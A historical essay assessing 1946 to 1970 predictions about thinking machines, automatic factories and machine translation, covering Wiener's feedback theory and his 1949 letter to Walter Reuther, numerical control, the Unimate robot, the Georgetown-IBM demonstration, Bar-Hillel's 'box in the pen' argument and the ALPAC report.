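# Cybernetic predictions of thinking machines and automatic factories, 1946 to 1970, and how they fared

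## Cybernetics, automation and what had been built by the 1950s

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in a 1948 book, taking the word from the Greek for "steersman". He built the field on feedback, which means measuring the result of an action and using the error to correct the next one. Between 1946 and 1970, cyberneticians and the first researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) predicted, sometimes with a date, that machines would soon think, learn, translate, beat the world chess champion and run factories without workers.

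The industrial forecasts relied on the related idea of automation, which means using machines to control and correct a process as well as power it. A steam engine can drive a lathe, but a machinist still has to measure the part and adjust the cut. With automation, machines do the measuring and adjusting too. An automatic factory is one that runs without production workers. In the 1960s, writers called automation combined with computers "cybernation."

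### How feedback works

A motor must raise an anti-aircraft gun from 20 degrees above the horizon to 30. A sensor reads the gun's angle, a circuit subtracts it from the wanted angle to get an error of 10 degrees, and the motor turns the gun by some fraction of that error. The loop then repeats. If the motor removes half the error on each pass, the error falls from 10 degrees to 5, 2.5 and 1.25, and the gun settles close to 30 degrees. The designer does not need to know exactly how stiff the bearings are or how hard the wind will blow, because the next reading includes any error they cause. Wiener makes the same point in *Cybernetics* with a ship's steering engine. When friction holds back the tiller, the valves admit more steam on one side and the engine pushes harder, so the steering works much the same under light and heavy loads.

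The loop can also make the error worse. If the motor removes a fraction k of the error on each pass, the error remaining after n passes is (1 − k)ⁿ times the original. When k is between 0 and 1, the gun moves into position without overshooting. When k is between 1 and 2, it overshoots, but each swing is smaller than the last. When k is above 2, the swings grow. At k = 2.5, for example, an error of 10 becomes −15, then 22.5, then −33.75. In real machines, delay often causes the trouble, because the motor acts on a reading that is already out of date. Engineers called this oscillation "hunting", and it could wreck a steering engine.

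This kind of correction is called negative feedback because the signal opposes the error. Positive feedback, as in some amplifiers, adds to the input rather than correcting an error. A machine that uses negative feedback to reach a goal is a servomechanism. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) gave the example of a torpedo that seeks its target. The principle was old by then, as the physicist James Clerk Maxwell had published a paper on engine governors in 1868.

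### From gun control to a general science

Wiener came to feedback through his work on anti-aircraft fire. In September 1940, during the German raids on Britain, he offered his services to Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research. He took up the problem of aiming at aircraft, which had become so fast relative to the shells fired at them that a gunner had to aim at where the plane was going to be. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), an interview with the historian of science Peter Galison about the project, puts a shell's flight time at up to 20 seconds. A gunner could assume the plane would fly straight until the first shell burst, but then the pilot would probably start to zigzag.

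A pilot under fire could not zigzag freely. Too sharp a turn would knock him unconscious or break up the plane, the controls took time to change its path, and he tended to fall back on his training. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow therefore looked for a statistical pattern in the flight path. Their predictor took the record of a plane's recent movements and computed the forecast with the smallest mean square error, meaning the smallest average of (actual position − predicted position)². They found that the better an apparatus predicted smooth curves, the more easily a small jolt in the data set it oscillating.

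Cybernetics began with an anti-aircraft predictor that failed as a weapon. According to Najafi and Galison, it never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead, and even 10 seconds was too far. Wiener reported that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special equipment for predicting curved paths, although engineers later used the mathematics to smooth noisy signals. Pickering also judges in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project "was not a success". Yet the officials who saw the device found its short predictions uncanny, as if it had anticipated the pilot's intentions.

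Wiener kept the project's way of describing people. From the ground it made no difference whether a wobble in the flight path came from the pilot, the airframe or a gust of wind, so he treated pilot and plane as one servomechanism. He then described the Allied gunner in the same way, with his own delays between deciding, turning the controls and firing. If people at the controls behaved like feedback loops, they ought to fail in the same ways. Wiener and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any illness made patients overshoot and swing out of control when they reached for something. Rosenblueth immediately named purpose tremor, which he said doctors often linked to injury of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. When a patient with cerebellar disease lifts a glass of water, it swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth, until the water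 spills.

The three men turned this into a general claim in their 1943 paper. They proposed to study any object, living or not, by its inputs and outputs, and to call its behaviour purposeful when it could be interpreted as directed to a goal. They argued that all purposeful behaviour could be considered to need negative feedback. In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor objected that the definition covered nearly everything, including a clock that happened to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve and a brick that fell on a passer-by. Wiener and a colleague accepted that a roulette wheel with a weight added to its rim was purposeful, but answered that the wheel was passive while a guided missile actively corrected itself.

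Taylor's objection concerned the meaning of "purpose", but Rosenblueth and colleagues had themselves acknowledged a limit that mattered more for forecasting. They wrote that the same analysis of behaviour fitted machines and organisms, but that their inner workings differed deeply. They thought an engineer of 1943 could build a robot faster and stronger than an animal, but that its learning and memory would be "quite rudimentary". They also remarked that no machine could yet write a Sanskrit-Mandarin dictionary. The feedback loop gave engineers and physiologists a common account of aiming and reaching, but it did not show how much more a machine would need in order to think.

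### What the machines did and did not do

Optimism also had support from four developments of the 1940s, one of them a theory and three of them working hardware.

The theory came from the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts, who in 1943 published a mathematical model of nerve cells as switches. Each model neuron is either on or off, matching the 1 or 0 of a binary digit. It combines the signals reaching it and fires if the total reaches a threshold. With two inputs and a threshold of two, it fires only when both inputs are on, so it computes the logical operation "and". With a threshold of one, it computes "or". By wiring such units together, and letting some connections run in loops, McCulloch and Pitts could describe reasoning as a kind of circuit. When Pitts came to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that autumn, Wiener showed him vacuum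 tubes and explained that his networks could be built from them.

McCulloch and Pitts had shown what a network of ideal switches could compute, but not that brains work this way. Alwis (2023), in *Investigating AI's Challenges in Reasoning and Explanation from a Historical Perspective*, reports that brain scientists showed little enthusiasm for the simplified units. The model also lacked a practical method for training a network, which Frank Rosenblatt tried to supply with his perceptron of 1958.

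The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built an adaptive machine, the homeostat, from four electrical units, each of which sent current to the others. When someone disturbed it, the currents shifted and usually settled again. If a unit's current left its permitted range, a stepping switch kept changing that unit's connections to new, arbitrary settings until the whole machine was stable. Ashby called this ability to rewire itself into stability "ultrastability". The University of Illinois Archives date the first successful test to March 1948, while Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, dates the machine's construction to 1947.

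The homeostat demonstrated that a machine could find a solution its builder had not specified. It did so by blind trial, however, and kept no record of the settings that had worked before. This hardly mattered with four units, but a system with hundreds of interacting parts has vastly more settings to try, and the homeostat offered no way to narrow the search.

W. Grey Walter, a specialist in brain waves at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, built small wheeled robots that he called tortoises. Husbands and Holland's *The Ratio Club* describes them as the first autonomous mobile robots. Each had a light sensor, a touch contact and an analogue electronic circuit with two vacuum tubes. A tortoise roamed until it detected a light, drove towards it, veered off when the light grew too strong, and worked its way round obstacles. When its battery ran low, its circuit responded less strongly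 to light, so the lamp in its hutch no longer repelled it and it could drive in to recharge. Observers saw something lifelike in this. Walter's point was that so few parts could produce such varied behaviour. But the basic tortoise did not learn, had no map of the room and could not tell a chair leg from anything else that closed its touch contact.

The stored-program computer mattered most for the later predictions. In the summer of 1940 Wiener sent Bush a memorandum recommending digital computing machines that used electronic tubes and binary numbers, ran from start to finish without human intervention, and had a fast, erasable memory. The proposal did not get priority at that stage of the war, but other groups arrived at similar designs. In June 1948 a team at the University of Manchester ran the first program held in a computer's own electronic memory. Keeping the instructions in memory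 let one machine switch tasks without being rewired. The first Manchester machine held only 32 words of instructions and data, and its first program searched for the largest factor of a number.

These computers calculated far faster than people but did only what a programmer had spelled out. Whether they could go beyond their instructions was an open question until Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program. It scored each position with a weighted sum of several features of the board and adjusted the weights from experience. In the second edition of his book, Wiener reported that such a program could defeat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of learning. This was machine learning, though in a game with fixed rules, a small board and an unambiguous result.

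### Who made the predictions

"Cybernetics school" is a loose label for the people behind the forecasts. Wiener, Ashby and Walter clearly belong to it. In the United States the field took shape at a wartime meeting in Princeton and then at the Macy conferences, which a medical foundation sponsored from 1946 to 1953. Mathematicians and engineers met physiologists there, and later anthropologists such as Margaret Mead. McCulloch, who chaired the conferences, explained the common ground in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*: information travelled round a feedback loop, and the energy involved did not matter.

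British cybernetics had its own origins. The psychologist Kenneth Craik argued in 1943 that the mind is a machine that builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events. He died in a traffic accident two years later, at 31. In 1949 the neurologist John Bates founded the Ratio Club, a dining club that met in the basement of a London hospital. According to Husbands and Holland, Bates wanted people "who had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared", and he barred professors so that members could argue freely. The club's core members were brain scientists, whereas the early American group leaned towards mathematics. Ashby and Walter were founding members. Alan Turing, who had laid the theoretical foundations of the computer, joined after the first meeting, and the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with him on wartime codebreaking, joined later. The club gives both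 men a place in cybernetics, but they based their forecasts of thinking machines chiefly on digital computers.

Four other forecasters, Herbert Simon, Allen Newell, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, were founders of artificial intelligence. McCarthy and Minsky, with two colleagues, proposed the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire that gave the field its name. The organisers conjectured that every aspect of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Much of the work that followed was symbolic AI, in which a program applies written rules to symbols, for example to prove a theorem. Ashby and Walter had instead wanted a machine that stayed stable in a changing environment.

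McCarthy later recalled that he had chosen the new name partly to avoid association with cybernetics, but the two fields were never completely separate. Minsky had worked on neural networks as a student, Husbands and Holland find Craik's idea of internal models in the Dartmouth proposal, and Asaro traces AI's goal-directed search to the model that the homeostat embodied. Newspapers paid little attention to the difference between the fields. They called the early computers "electronic brains", a phrase that bothered Donald MacKay, a physicist in the Ratio Club who was convinced that the brain was not a digital computer. Such headlines could make a feedback controller, a robot tortoise and a theorem-proving program all seem like steps towards one thinking machine, and readers could take a forecast about any of them to apply to them all.

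### How to judge the predictions

Many quotations from this period circulate with the wrong date or without the sentence that qualified them, so each case has to start with the exact wording. For example, the phrase "a machine that learns" accurately described Samuel's checkers program, although no machine could learn a trade. The next step is to identify any deadline, counting from the year the forecaster spoke or published. A forecast without a deadline can still be right or wrong about what machines would do, but it can't be judged late.

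A forecast that depended on a condition, such as enough money or a larger memory, was not tested if that condition was never met. Where a deadline did pass, the two outcomes to record are what machines could do on that date and what they have done since. The delay factor is the number of years an event actually took divided by the number the forecast allowed, so a ten-year prediction that came true after thirty years has a delay factor of 3.

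The last distinction is between technical capability and use. A single match can show whether a machine can beat the chess champion. Wiener's 1949 forecast of a factory without employees is harder to settle, because engineers may be able to build such a factory long before owners find it cheaper than paying workers.

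## Norbert Wiener's factory without employees, 1949

Wiener made this forecast in a letter of 13 August 1949 to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers. A large company had asked Wiener whether it should start making servomechanisms. He refused to advise it and wrote to the union instead. In the letter, which is online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), he describes the machinery he would have recommended, guesses when it would cause a crisis and offers Reuther his help.

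Wiener did not name the company, but it was probably General Electric (GE). In *Forces of Production*, a history of automated machine tools, Noble (2011) reports that two GE men approached Wiener that spring and that he turned both down. Wiener had also raised the matter with a union researcher and an official of the typographers' union, but they were too busy with immediate disputes to take it up.

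### The design

Wiener wanted a small, cheap, fast computer at the centre of the factory. Photoelectric cells, thermometers and other instruments would take readings, and a converter would turn them into numbers. The computer would follow its instructions to produce new numbers, which other apparatus would turn into the motion of shafts. Sensors would then send the shafts' actual positions back to the computer. The anti-aircraft gun used the same feedback loop, but with a fixed circuit instead of a computer.

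The computer made the loop adaptable. Factories already had screw machines that cut screws without a mechanic watching the cutter, but these machines could do little else. A specialist would give Wiener's apparatus a new job by writing new instructions, a step Wiener called "taping" because computers of the time read instructions from tape. Manufacturers could therefore mass-produce one kind of apparatus for many industries. Wiener told Reuther that the apparatus would "undoubtedly lead to the factory without employees", and gave the automatic car assembly line as an example.

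He described such a line in more detail in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), which he revised in 1954. In his example, a machine drills a car frame. The factory leaves a few metal lugs on the frame and machines them smooth to serve as reference points. Spots of paint guide a photoelectric device, which brings the drill to roughly the right place. The drill then moves up against the lugs, firmly enough to fix its position without doing damage. Instruments also record the results of earlier steps. Without them, a shaft could turn exactly as ordered while a worn drill spoiled one frame after another.

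Wiener expected readers to object that computers cost too much. The largest ones cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but he argued that much of that price covered design work, because nearly every machine was a new model. If a manufacturer made a standard model in tens or twenties, he thought the price would fall to tens of thousands of dollars. A smaller computer, good enough to control a factory, might cost a few thousand. He was right that prices would fall, but too hopeful about how soon. The PDP-8, the first small computer to sell in large numbers, cost about $18,000 when it appeared in 1965.

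The weakest part of Wiener's design was its substitute for the human hand. He thought engineers had already solved the problem of sensing, and that motors and clutches could do much of the moving. He conceded, but only briefly, that they would still have to invent some devices to do what a hand does with the help of an eye. Most of the work on a car assembly line is of this kind. People pick loose parts out of bins, turn them the right way round and fit them into awkward places. The instruments Wiener listed could measure the thickness of paper or the acidity of a liquid, but they couldn't locate a loose part in a bin.

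### What the dates referred to

In the letter, Wiener guessed that "a critical situation is bound to arise" in "some ten to twenty years", which means between 1959 and 1969. He meant the unemployment that factories without employees would cause, and he gave no date for the factories themselves. If a war took workers into the armed forces and industry had to replace them at once, he thought a concentrated effort might lead to large-scale industrial unemployment within two years.

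*The Human Use of Human Beings* repeats the figure of ten to twenty years, but as Wiener's estimate of how long the new tools will take "to come into their own", which could happen without any crisis. Its wartime figures also differ. Radar had taken about two years to become effective on the battlefield, and Wiener expected the automatic factory to take hardly longer in another great war. The automatic age would then be "in full swing within less than five years".

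The estimate was already in the book's first edition, and the *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* quoted it on 18 August 1950 in an article transcribed by the blog Afflictor. Wiener did not change the number when he revised the book, so counting from the 1954 edition gives a final deadline of 1974. It is fairer to count from 1949 or 1950, when he first made the prediction. He hedged more in the book than in the letter. He called the figure a rough estimate, expected the pace to vary greatly between industries, and wrote that the dates were largely an economic matter on which he was not an expert.

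Wiener's third account was a 1949 essay for the *New York Times*. According to io9's *The Lost 1949 Essay That Predicted The Computerized World We Live In*, the newspaper asked for repeated rewrites and printed none of it until decades later. The MIT archives hold the third version, *The Machine Age* (1949). In the passage io9 quotes, Wiener warns that the machines have "a great capacity for upsetting the present basis of industry", but he sets no deadline, so the dates come from the letter and the book.

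Wiener's two-year wartime forecast assumed a war that emptied the factories and made it urgent to replace the workers, and his book gave the example of a war with Russia. The Korean War, which began in June 1950, shortly before the book came out, did not meet that condition. The United States never fought a war that did, so the forecast was never tested.

### Other plans for the automatic factory

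Wiener told Reuther that these ideas were "very much in the air". *Fortune* had already published "Machines Without Men" in November 1946, by two Canadians, the inventor Eric Leaver and the physicist J. J. Brown. Their plan, as Noble describes it, closely resembles Wiener's. One group of machines would collect, store and process information. A second would turn the results into commands and check by feedback that the motors had carried them out. A third would do the physical work, using "hand-arm machines" that we would now call industrial robots. Engineers would turn a blueprint into a list of operations, and the computer would direct everything from machining to packaging. The only remaining employees would be managers, engineers and technicians.

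Leaver and Brown wanted engineers to design machines around functions such as cutting or holding, rather than around a single product. A factory could then change products without scrapping its equipment. They called the worker who tends a machine "at best a makeshift" and admitted that the change might bring waves of temporary unemployment. They argued that the total labour force must not shrink, because automatic factories needed customers with wages to spend. They proposed retraining, higher pay and a working week of two or three days. *Fortune*'s claim that laborless machines were "closer than ever" is too vague to count as a deadline.

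The optimists could point to the automatic plant for car frames that the A. O. Smith company had opened in Milwaukee around 1920, long before the electronic computer. Thirty years later, Time described it as a machine nearly two blocks long, whose mechanical arms drew in flat steel, shaped it and riveted it into 10,000 frames a day. The plant still needed 75 men to operate it, but it made about 133 frames a day for each of them. However, it reached that output with machinery built to make one kind of product in enormous numbers.

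Del Harder, a Ford executive, coined the word "automation" in 1947 for machinery that moved parts automatically from one machine to the next. By October 1948 his automation department had approved some 500 devices at a cost of $3 million, and expected them to raise production by 20 per cent and eliminate 1,000 jobs. Noble points out that this machinery used almost no feedback and hardly any computers. The car industry was therefore already automating rapidly when Wiener wrote to Reuther, but without the apparatus his letter described.

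John Diebold, a young American management consultant, argued in his 1952 book *Automation: The Advent of the Automatic Factory* that a company could not just add controls to its existing machines. It had to redesign the product and the process so that machines could do the work. A part that a person can easily pick up and fit may have no surface by which a machine can hold or locate it. Wiener's metal lugs are a small example of such redesign. The need for redesign also makes a quick change less likely, because a company may have to replace much of its plant at the same time.

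Time reported on a managers' dinner in the early 1950s at which Wiener gave his usual warning and Luther Gulick, president of the Institute of Public Administration, made a bolder prediction. Gulick said that machines could replace 78.4 per cent of the men in factories with more than 100 employees, and he expected them to replace about 7.5 million workers within ten years. An executive of Remington Rand, which made the UNIVAC computer, replied that people had always accepted new tools gradually. The executive was closer to right. American manufacturing employment rose from 15.5 million in 1948 to 16.5 million in 1960, according to the encyclopedia article *Automation*, written in the 1960s. Machines did replace many workers in those years, but a far smaller share than Gulick predicted.

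### The factories of 1959 to 1969

Wiener had written that automatic control was already common where material flowed continuously, as in paper mills, steel-rolling mills and oil refineries. These industries went furthest toward full automation. A refinery has no loose parts to pick up, and the instruments of the time could measure temperature, pressure and flow. In 1959, the first year of the period Wiener had predicted, Texaco put a computer in direct control of a processing unit at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas.

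Refineries also shed many workers. At Humble Oil's plant in Baytown, Texas, the workforce fell from 6,752 in 1948 to 3,816 in 1962, and about 80 per cent of the loss was among production workers. When workers at Shell's Houston refinery went on strike in August 1962, supervisors kept it running at nearly full capacity. Noble uses the episode to show how automation made strikes less effective. It also shows how close a refinery could come to running without production workers, at least for a time. But the supervisors still had to be there, and *Automation* reports that people still controlled the process in most refineries in the mid-1960s.

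Outside such industries, the word "automation" covered very different degrees of mechanisation. James Bright of Harvard Business School studied automated plants in the field and published the results in 1958. He divided production technology into 17 levels rather than asking whether a whole factory was automatic. The lowest level was work by hand, followed by work with hand tools. Higher up, machines selected the right action without human help, and at the top they corrected their own performance or anticipated what was needed and adjusted in advance.

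Bright's scale shows why a visitor could easily overestimate how automated a plant was. One station on a line might stand near the top of the scale while a worker at the next one loaded parts by hand. *Automation* makes this point about most manufacturing, including plants that people called automated. It gives the example of a seamless-pipe mill that one researcher had described as an automatic factory, although people still worked there. The new production line cut the number of workers from 20 to 9 and quadrupled output, so each worker produced almost nine times as much as before.

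Surveys from the 1960s give the same impression on a larger scale. The publisher McGraw-Hill found that 21,000 of 32,000 manufacturing plants with more than 100 employees had some automatic control, measurement or data-handling equipment. In 1963 manufacturers spent nearly $7 billion on machinery they considered automatic or advanced, or 18 per cent of their investment, up from 11 per cent in 1955. These figures may be unreliable, because each company decided for itself what counted as advanced, and some of the "control systems" may have been little more than circuit breakers. *Automation* concludes that the techniques had spread "widely, but not very deeply". Few processes ran from raw material to finished product without human intervention.

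The article also explains what held them back. Automatic lines were expensive to alter, so they suited companies that made long runs of one product, and they needed uniform materials. A machinist could easily adjust the tool if a piece of steel was too hard, but an automatic machine could not. Wiener had foreseen that small businesses such as the corner grocery and the corner garage would not adopt the new machines, because the capital cost would be too high or the work too varied. Variety was also a problem in large factories, especially in metalworking, where most plants made parts in small batches.

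### Numerical control, record-playback and the first robot

Engineers had two ways to automate a machine tool that made small batches. With numerical control, a programmer works out every movement of the cutter from a drawing of the part and writes the movements as numbers on a tape. The control unit reads the tape and drives the motors. MIT developed this method with US Air Force money and demonstrated it in 1952. With record-playback, a skilled machinist makes the first part by hand while a tape records how the machine moves. The machine then plays the tape back to make more. Noble compares numerical control to a loom that runs on punched cards and record-playback to a player piano that reproduces a pianist's performance.

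Record-playback came before numerical control. Leaver built a version and demonstrated it on a lathe in 1947, the same year GE engineers in Schenectady, New York, showed theirs. The GE machine reproduced movements to within a thousandth of an inch, as accurately as any comparable template-copying machine on the market, and it didn't need a mathematician to prepare the tape. But industry and the Air Force put their effort into numerical control, and record-playback nearly disappeared from machine tools.

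Noble argues that managers preferred numerical control because it moved decisions from the shop floor to the office. GE lost a bitter strike in 1946, months before its engineers began the project, and spent the following years trying to regain control over the pace of work. One designer of numerical controls complained that manual programming left the order of operations and the cutting speeds to the machine operator. In a 1968 study for the British Trades Union Congress, the consultant Erik Christenson found that machinists kept control of the work, and their rates of pay, where they programmed the machines by hand.

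The complaint and the British study are good evidence that the choice of method mattered to managers and workers. The strike is weaker evidence, because it shows that GE had a motive but not that the motive decided the choice. Numerical control also had a technical advantage, because it could make shapes that no machinist could cut by hand, and the Air Force needed complicated aircraft parts. Noble accepts that record-playback was limited to what a machinist could do, but estimates that this covered more than 90 per cent of metalworking. Record-playback's designers at GE promoted it as a way to multiply the work of a few outstanding machinists and hire lower-paid operators for the rest, not as a way to protect jobs.

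Neither method produced a factory without employees. Most of the designers believed that once they had a good tape, an unskilled worker would only need to load and unload the machine. But a tape that was correct for the first part could be wrong for the fiftieth, after the tool had worn or the temperature had changed, so someone still had to notice and step in. The machines of the 1960s had good feedback about the cutter's position but very little about the part's condition, although Wiener's plan called for both.

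Record-playback survived in robots. In 1961 General Motors installed the first industrial robot, the Unimate, at a plant in New Jersey, where it lifted hot metal castings out of a die-casting machine. An operator led the arm through the job once, and the robot stored the positions and repeated them. This was the first commercial solution, though a partial one, to the problem of replacing the human hand, which Wiener had passed over. The Unimate could not see, so each casting had to arrive in the same place, and a person still had to do any job in which the parts lay loose.

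By 1969, engineers had built each main part of Wiener's apparatus and put it to work somewhere, but a car assembly line still employed thousands of people. Wiener's forecast of a critical situation within twenty years was wrong. Fear of automation was strong enough for a national commission to report on it in 1966, but American unemployment in 1969 was only about 3.5 per cent. His estimate that the new tools would "come into their own" by then is harder to judge, because he did not say how many factories would have to use them. It had largely come true in oil refining but had barely begun to come true in assembly work.

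### The economic objection

Employers had an answer to Wiener from the start. *Calling All Jobs*, a 1954 pamphlet from the National Association of Manufacturers about the automatic factory, promised that jobs would increase as machines became more efficient, just as they had in the past. A later essay, *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, argues that Wiener ignored the ways an economy adjusts and could have reasoned better by studying how earlier inventions had affected employment.

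The essay borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. Suppose a hot dog takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so 30 units produce ten hot dogs in buns. If a machine halves the labour needed for a hot dog, the same amount of food takes only 20 units, and a third of the workers would lose their jobs if output stayed the same. But if some of the hot dog makers move to making buns, the original 30 units produce 15 hot dogs in buns, and everyone keeps working.

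A reader replied below the essay that Wiener's claim was conditional. Wiener had written that the average person would have nothing worth selling once the second industrial revolution was complete, with machines taking over routine judgment as engines had taken over physical power. The reader said that this had not happened, and that if it did, the essay's example would fail because machines would also make the buns, for less than a worker needs to live on. The essay's author answered that Wiener must have expected this soon, since he was already contacting unions. The reader replied that Wiener was then wrong about the speed of technical progress, not about economics.

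The reply works for the general claim but only partly for the letter to Reuther. There Wiener predicted a crisis from automatic factories alone, though by his own account machines would leave plenty of other work untouched in small shops, in garages and on farms. He needed to explain why displaced factory workers could not move into such jobs, perhaps at lower pay. He argued that an automatic machine is the economic equivalent of a slave, and that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept its conditions. That argument applies directly only to workers whose jobs a machine can do, although displaced workers looking for jobs could also push down a garage mechanic's pay.

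Wiener did consider economics. He estimated what the computers might cost and saw that small firms could not afford them. Economists, too, did not think that full employment was guaranteed. *Automation* describes one way Wiener's fear could have come true without machines that did every job. If an automatic plant costs no more than an ordinary one, companies may spend less on new equipment for each unit they produce. Unless they also replace old plants faster, investment can fall below what people save, which reduces total demand and employment. The article found little evidence that workers displaced by machines were having more trouble finding new jobs in the 1960s than in earlier periods.

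## Machine translation and the problem of common sense, from 1954

Wiener was far more cautious about language than about factories. In March 1947 Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation who had overseen Wiener's wartime work on aiming anti-aircraft guns, wrote to ask him whether a computer could translate. Weaver suggested starting with scientific texts, where fewer words have several meanings, and accepting clumsy English if readers could understand it. He guessed that codebreakers had learned to read messages by machine without knowing what language the messages were written in, and he wondered whether a computer could treat a Russian article as English in code.

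In their letters, Weaver and Wiener (1947) disagreed about how much of language a machine could handle. Wiener thought that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague, and their connotations too wide, for machine translation to be very hopeful. Even Basic English, a simplified English with a tiny vocabulary, gave words such as "get" a great many meanings. Weaver replied that a machine could store the combinations of words. A vocabulary of 2,000 words gives four million pairs, which he did not consider a formidable number for a modern computer. His table would have handled "get up" and "get over", but not a word whose meaning depends on something several sentences back or on a fact not stated in the text.

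Weaver went ahead anyway and reprinted his letter in a memorandum, Weaver (1949), which he sent to about two hundred acquaintances. Research groups soon formed at several American universities.

### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

Léon Dostert, a linguist at Georgetown University in Washington, had organised the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials. He went to the first conference on machine translation, at MIT in June 1952, as a sceptic. John Hutchins, the historian of the field, writes in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that Dostert left convinced that a small working experiment would achieve more than further theory. IBM agreed to collaborate, and on 7 January 1954 its 701 computer translated Russian into English before an audience in New York.

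The program had six rules and a dictionary of 250 Russian entries. IBM's press release *701 Translator* (1954) explains how the rules worked. The linguists attached numbered tags to the dictionary entries, and these determined when the computer would swap two words, choose between meanings, leave a word out or put one in. For example, the Russian word "o" can mean "about" or "of". Its tag, 141, made the computer check an earlier word for tag 241 or 242. "Nauka", which means "science", carried 242, which selected the second meaning, so the computer printed "science of" rather than "science about".

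An operator who knew no Russian punched more than sixty Russian sentences onto cards, and the computer produced a translation every six or seven seconds. Most of the sentences were about chemistry, including one on making starch from potatoes, but reporters preferred "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The linguists had chosen the sentences and the dictionary together, so they had prepared the computer for every word and construction it had to translate.

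Dostert then predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" the electronic conversion of meaning "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". He limited the forecast to certain subject areas, hedged it with "may well", and warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English one out at the other. Later retellings often turn it into a promise that translation would be a solved problem. He was less cautious with figures, and IBM reports his estimate that scientific and technical literature in general might need as many as a hundred rules. Plumb (1954) reported in the *New York Times* that Cuthbert Hurd of IBM expected a machine designed for translation within three to five years.

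One newspaper went further and predicted that the machine would understand a sentence about a woman who taxied her plane on the apron and then went home to do housework. Hutchins suspects that the reporter made this up, since no other paper carried it. The sentence was still a good example of the difficulty, because "taxi" and "apron" each have a second meaning that only the situation rules out.

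Dostert's forecast had not come true by its deadline, between 1957 and 1959, although funding and staff had grown. The Israeli logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom MIT had hired in 1951 to survey the field, estimated that the equivalent of about three full-time researchers were working on it in 1952, on little more than $10,000 a year. By the end of 1958 it occupied the equivalent of 200 to 250 people, at a cost of $3 million that year. He visited almost all the main American groups in October and November 1958 and wrote up his findings the following spring. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) reports that one Georgetown group claimed to have a fully automatic, high-quality method for Russian chemistry. At its recent demonstration, the machine had mostly translated text that the group had already analysed. When it received a passage whose sentence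 structure nobody had prepared, the translation was far from high quality and sometimes ungrammatical.

### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel thought the problem went deeper than slow progress. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) gives a passage that a child could follow. Little John is looking for his toy box and is very happy when he finally finds it: "The box was in the pen."

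"Pen" can mean a thing to write with or an enclosure for a small child. Most languages have different words for the two, so a translator has to choose. Grammar does not help, because both meanings are nouns and either makes a grammatical sentence. Readers choose the enclosure because they know roughly how big writing pens, toy boxes and playpens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer make the same choice.

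Weaver's memorandum had proposed settling the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel answered that this works for intelligent readers, since writers write for them, but that Weaver had wrongly assumed it would also work for a machine. In a second pair of sentences, "The pen was in the inkstand" refers to a writing pen, while "The inkstand was in the pen" refers to an enclosure. Both sentences contain the same words, so a program that chooses the meaning of "pen" based on the presence of "inkstand" must get one of them wrong.

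His colleagues usually suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel called this "utterly chimerical" because it would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and because there is no end to the facts people know. Anyone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing each one, and he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine draw the right inferences at the right time. Macklovitch (1995) later made the same point about the pen, arguing that a machine needs to know the sizes of the objects and also to reason that a thing inside another thing must be the smaller of the two.

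Bar-Hillel's argument was incomplete as a proof because he ruled out only the methods of 1960, then treated the lack of any other proposal as evidence that no other method was possible. He also wavered about how much he had shown. In his survey he called full automation with high quality unattainable "altogether", but in the demonstration he said only that it was out of the question for the foreseeable future. He admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur and that a whole scientific article might not contain one.

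He had better evidence for a more modest claim, that early success made the remaining work look smaller than it was. Suppose a Russian sentence of twenty words has tens of thousands of possible English renderings. A program that settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four reduces these to 3⁴, or 81. That reduction overstates the program's progress, because the easy words were settled first and the last four may need knowledge that the program does not have. He thought the remaining fifth of the work would take many times the effort of the first four-fifths.

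### The ALPAC report

In 1964 three American government agencies that had funded machine translation research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee to review it. The committee's report, ALPAC (1966), defined machine translation as going from source text to useful target text without human translation or editing. It found that general scientific text had never been translated by that standard and that there was no immediate prospect of it. When the Georgetown project tried to produce a useful translation in 1962, after eight years of work, it needed human editors. The edited translation took slightly longer than ordinary translation and cost more.

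ALPAC printed passages from four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. One system translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". Another wrote "cages of different fabrics" where the article meant cells of different tissues, an example of Bar-Hillel's problem in a real scientific text. The committee also cited a reading test in physics in which people who used raw machine output were 10 per cent less accurate, worked 21 per cent more slowly and understood 29 per cent less than people who read a human translation.

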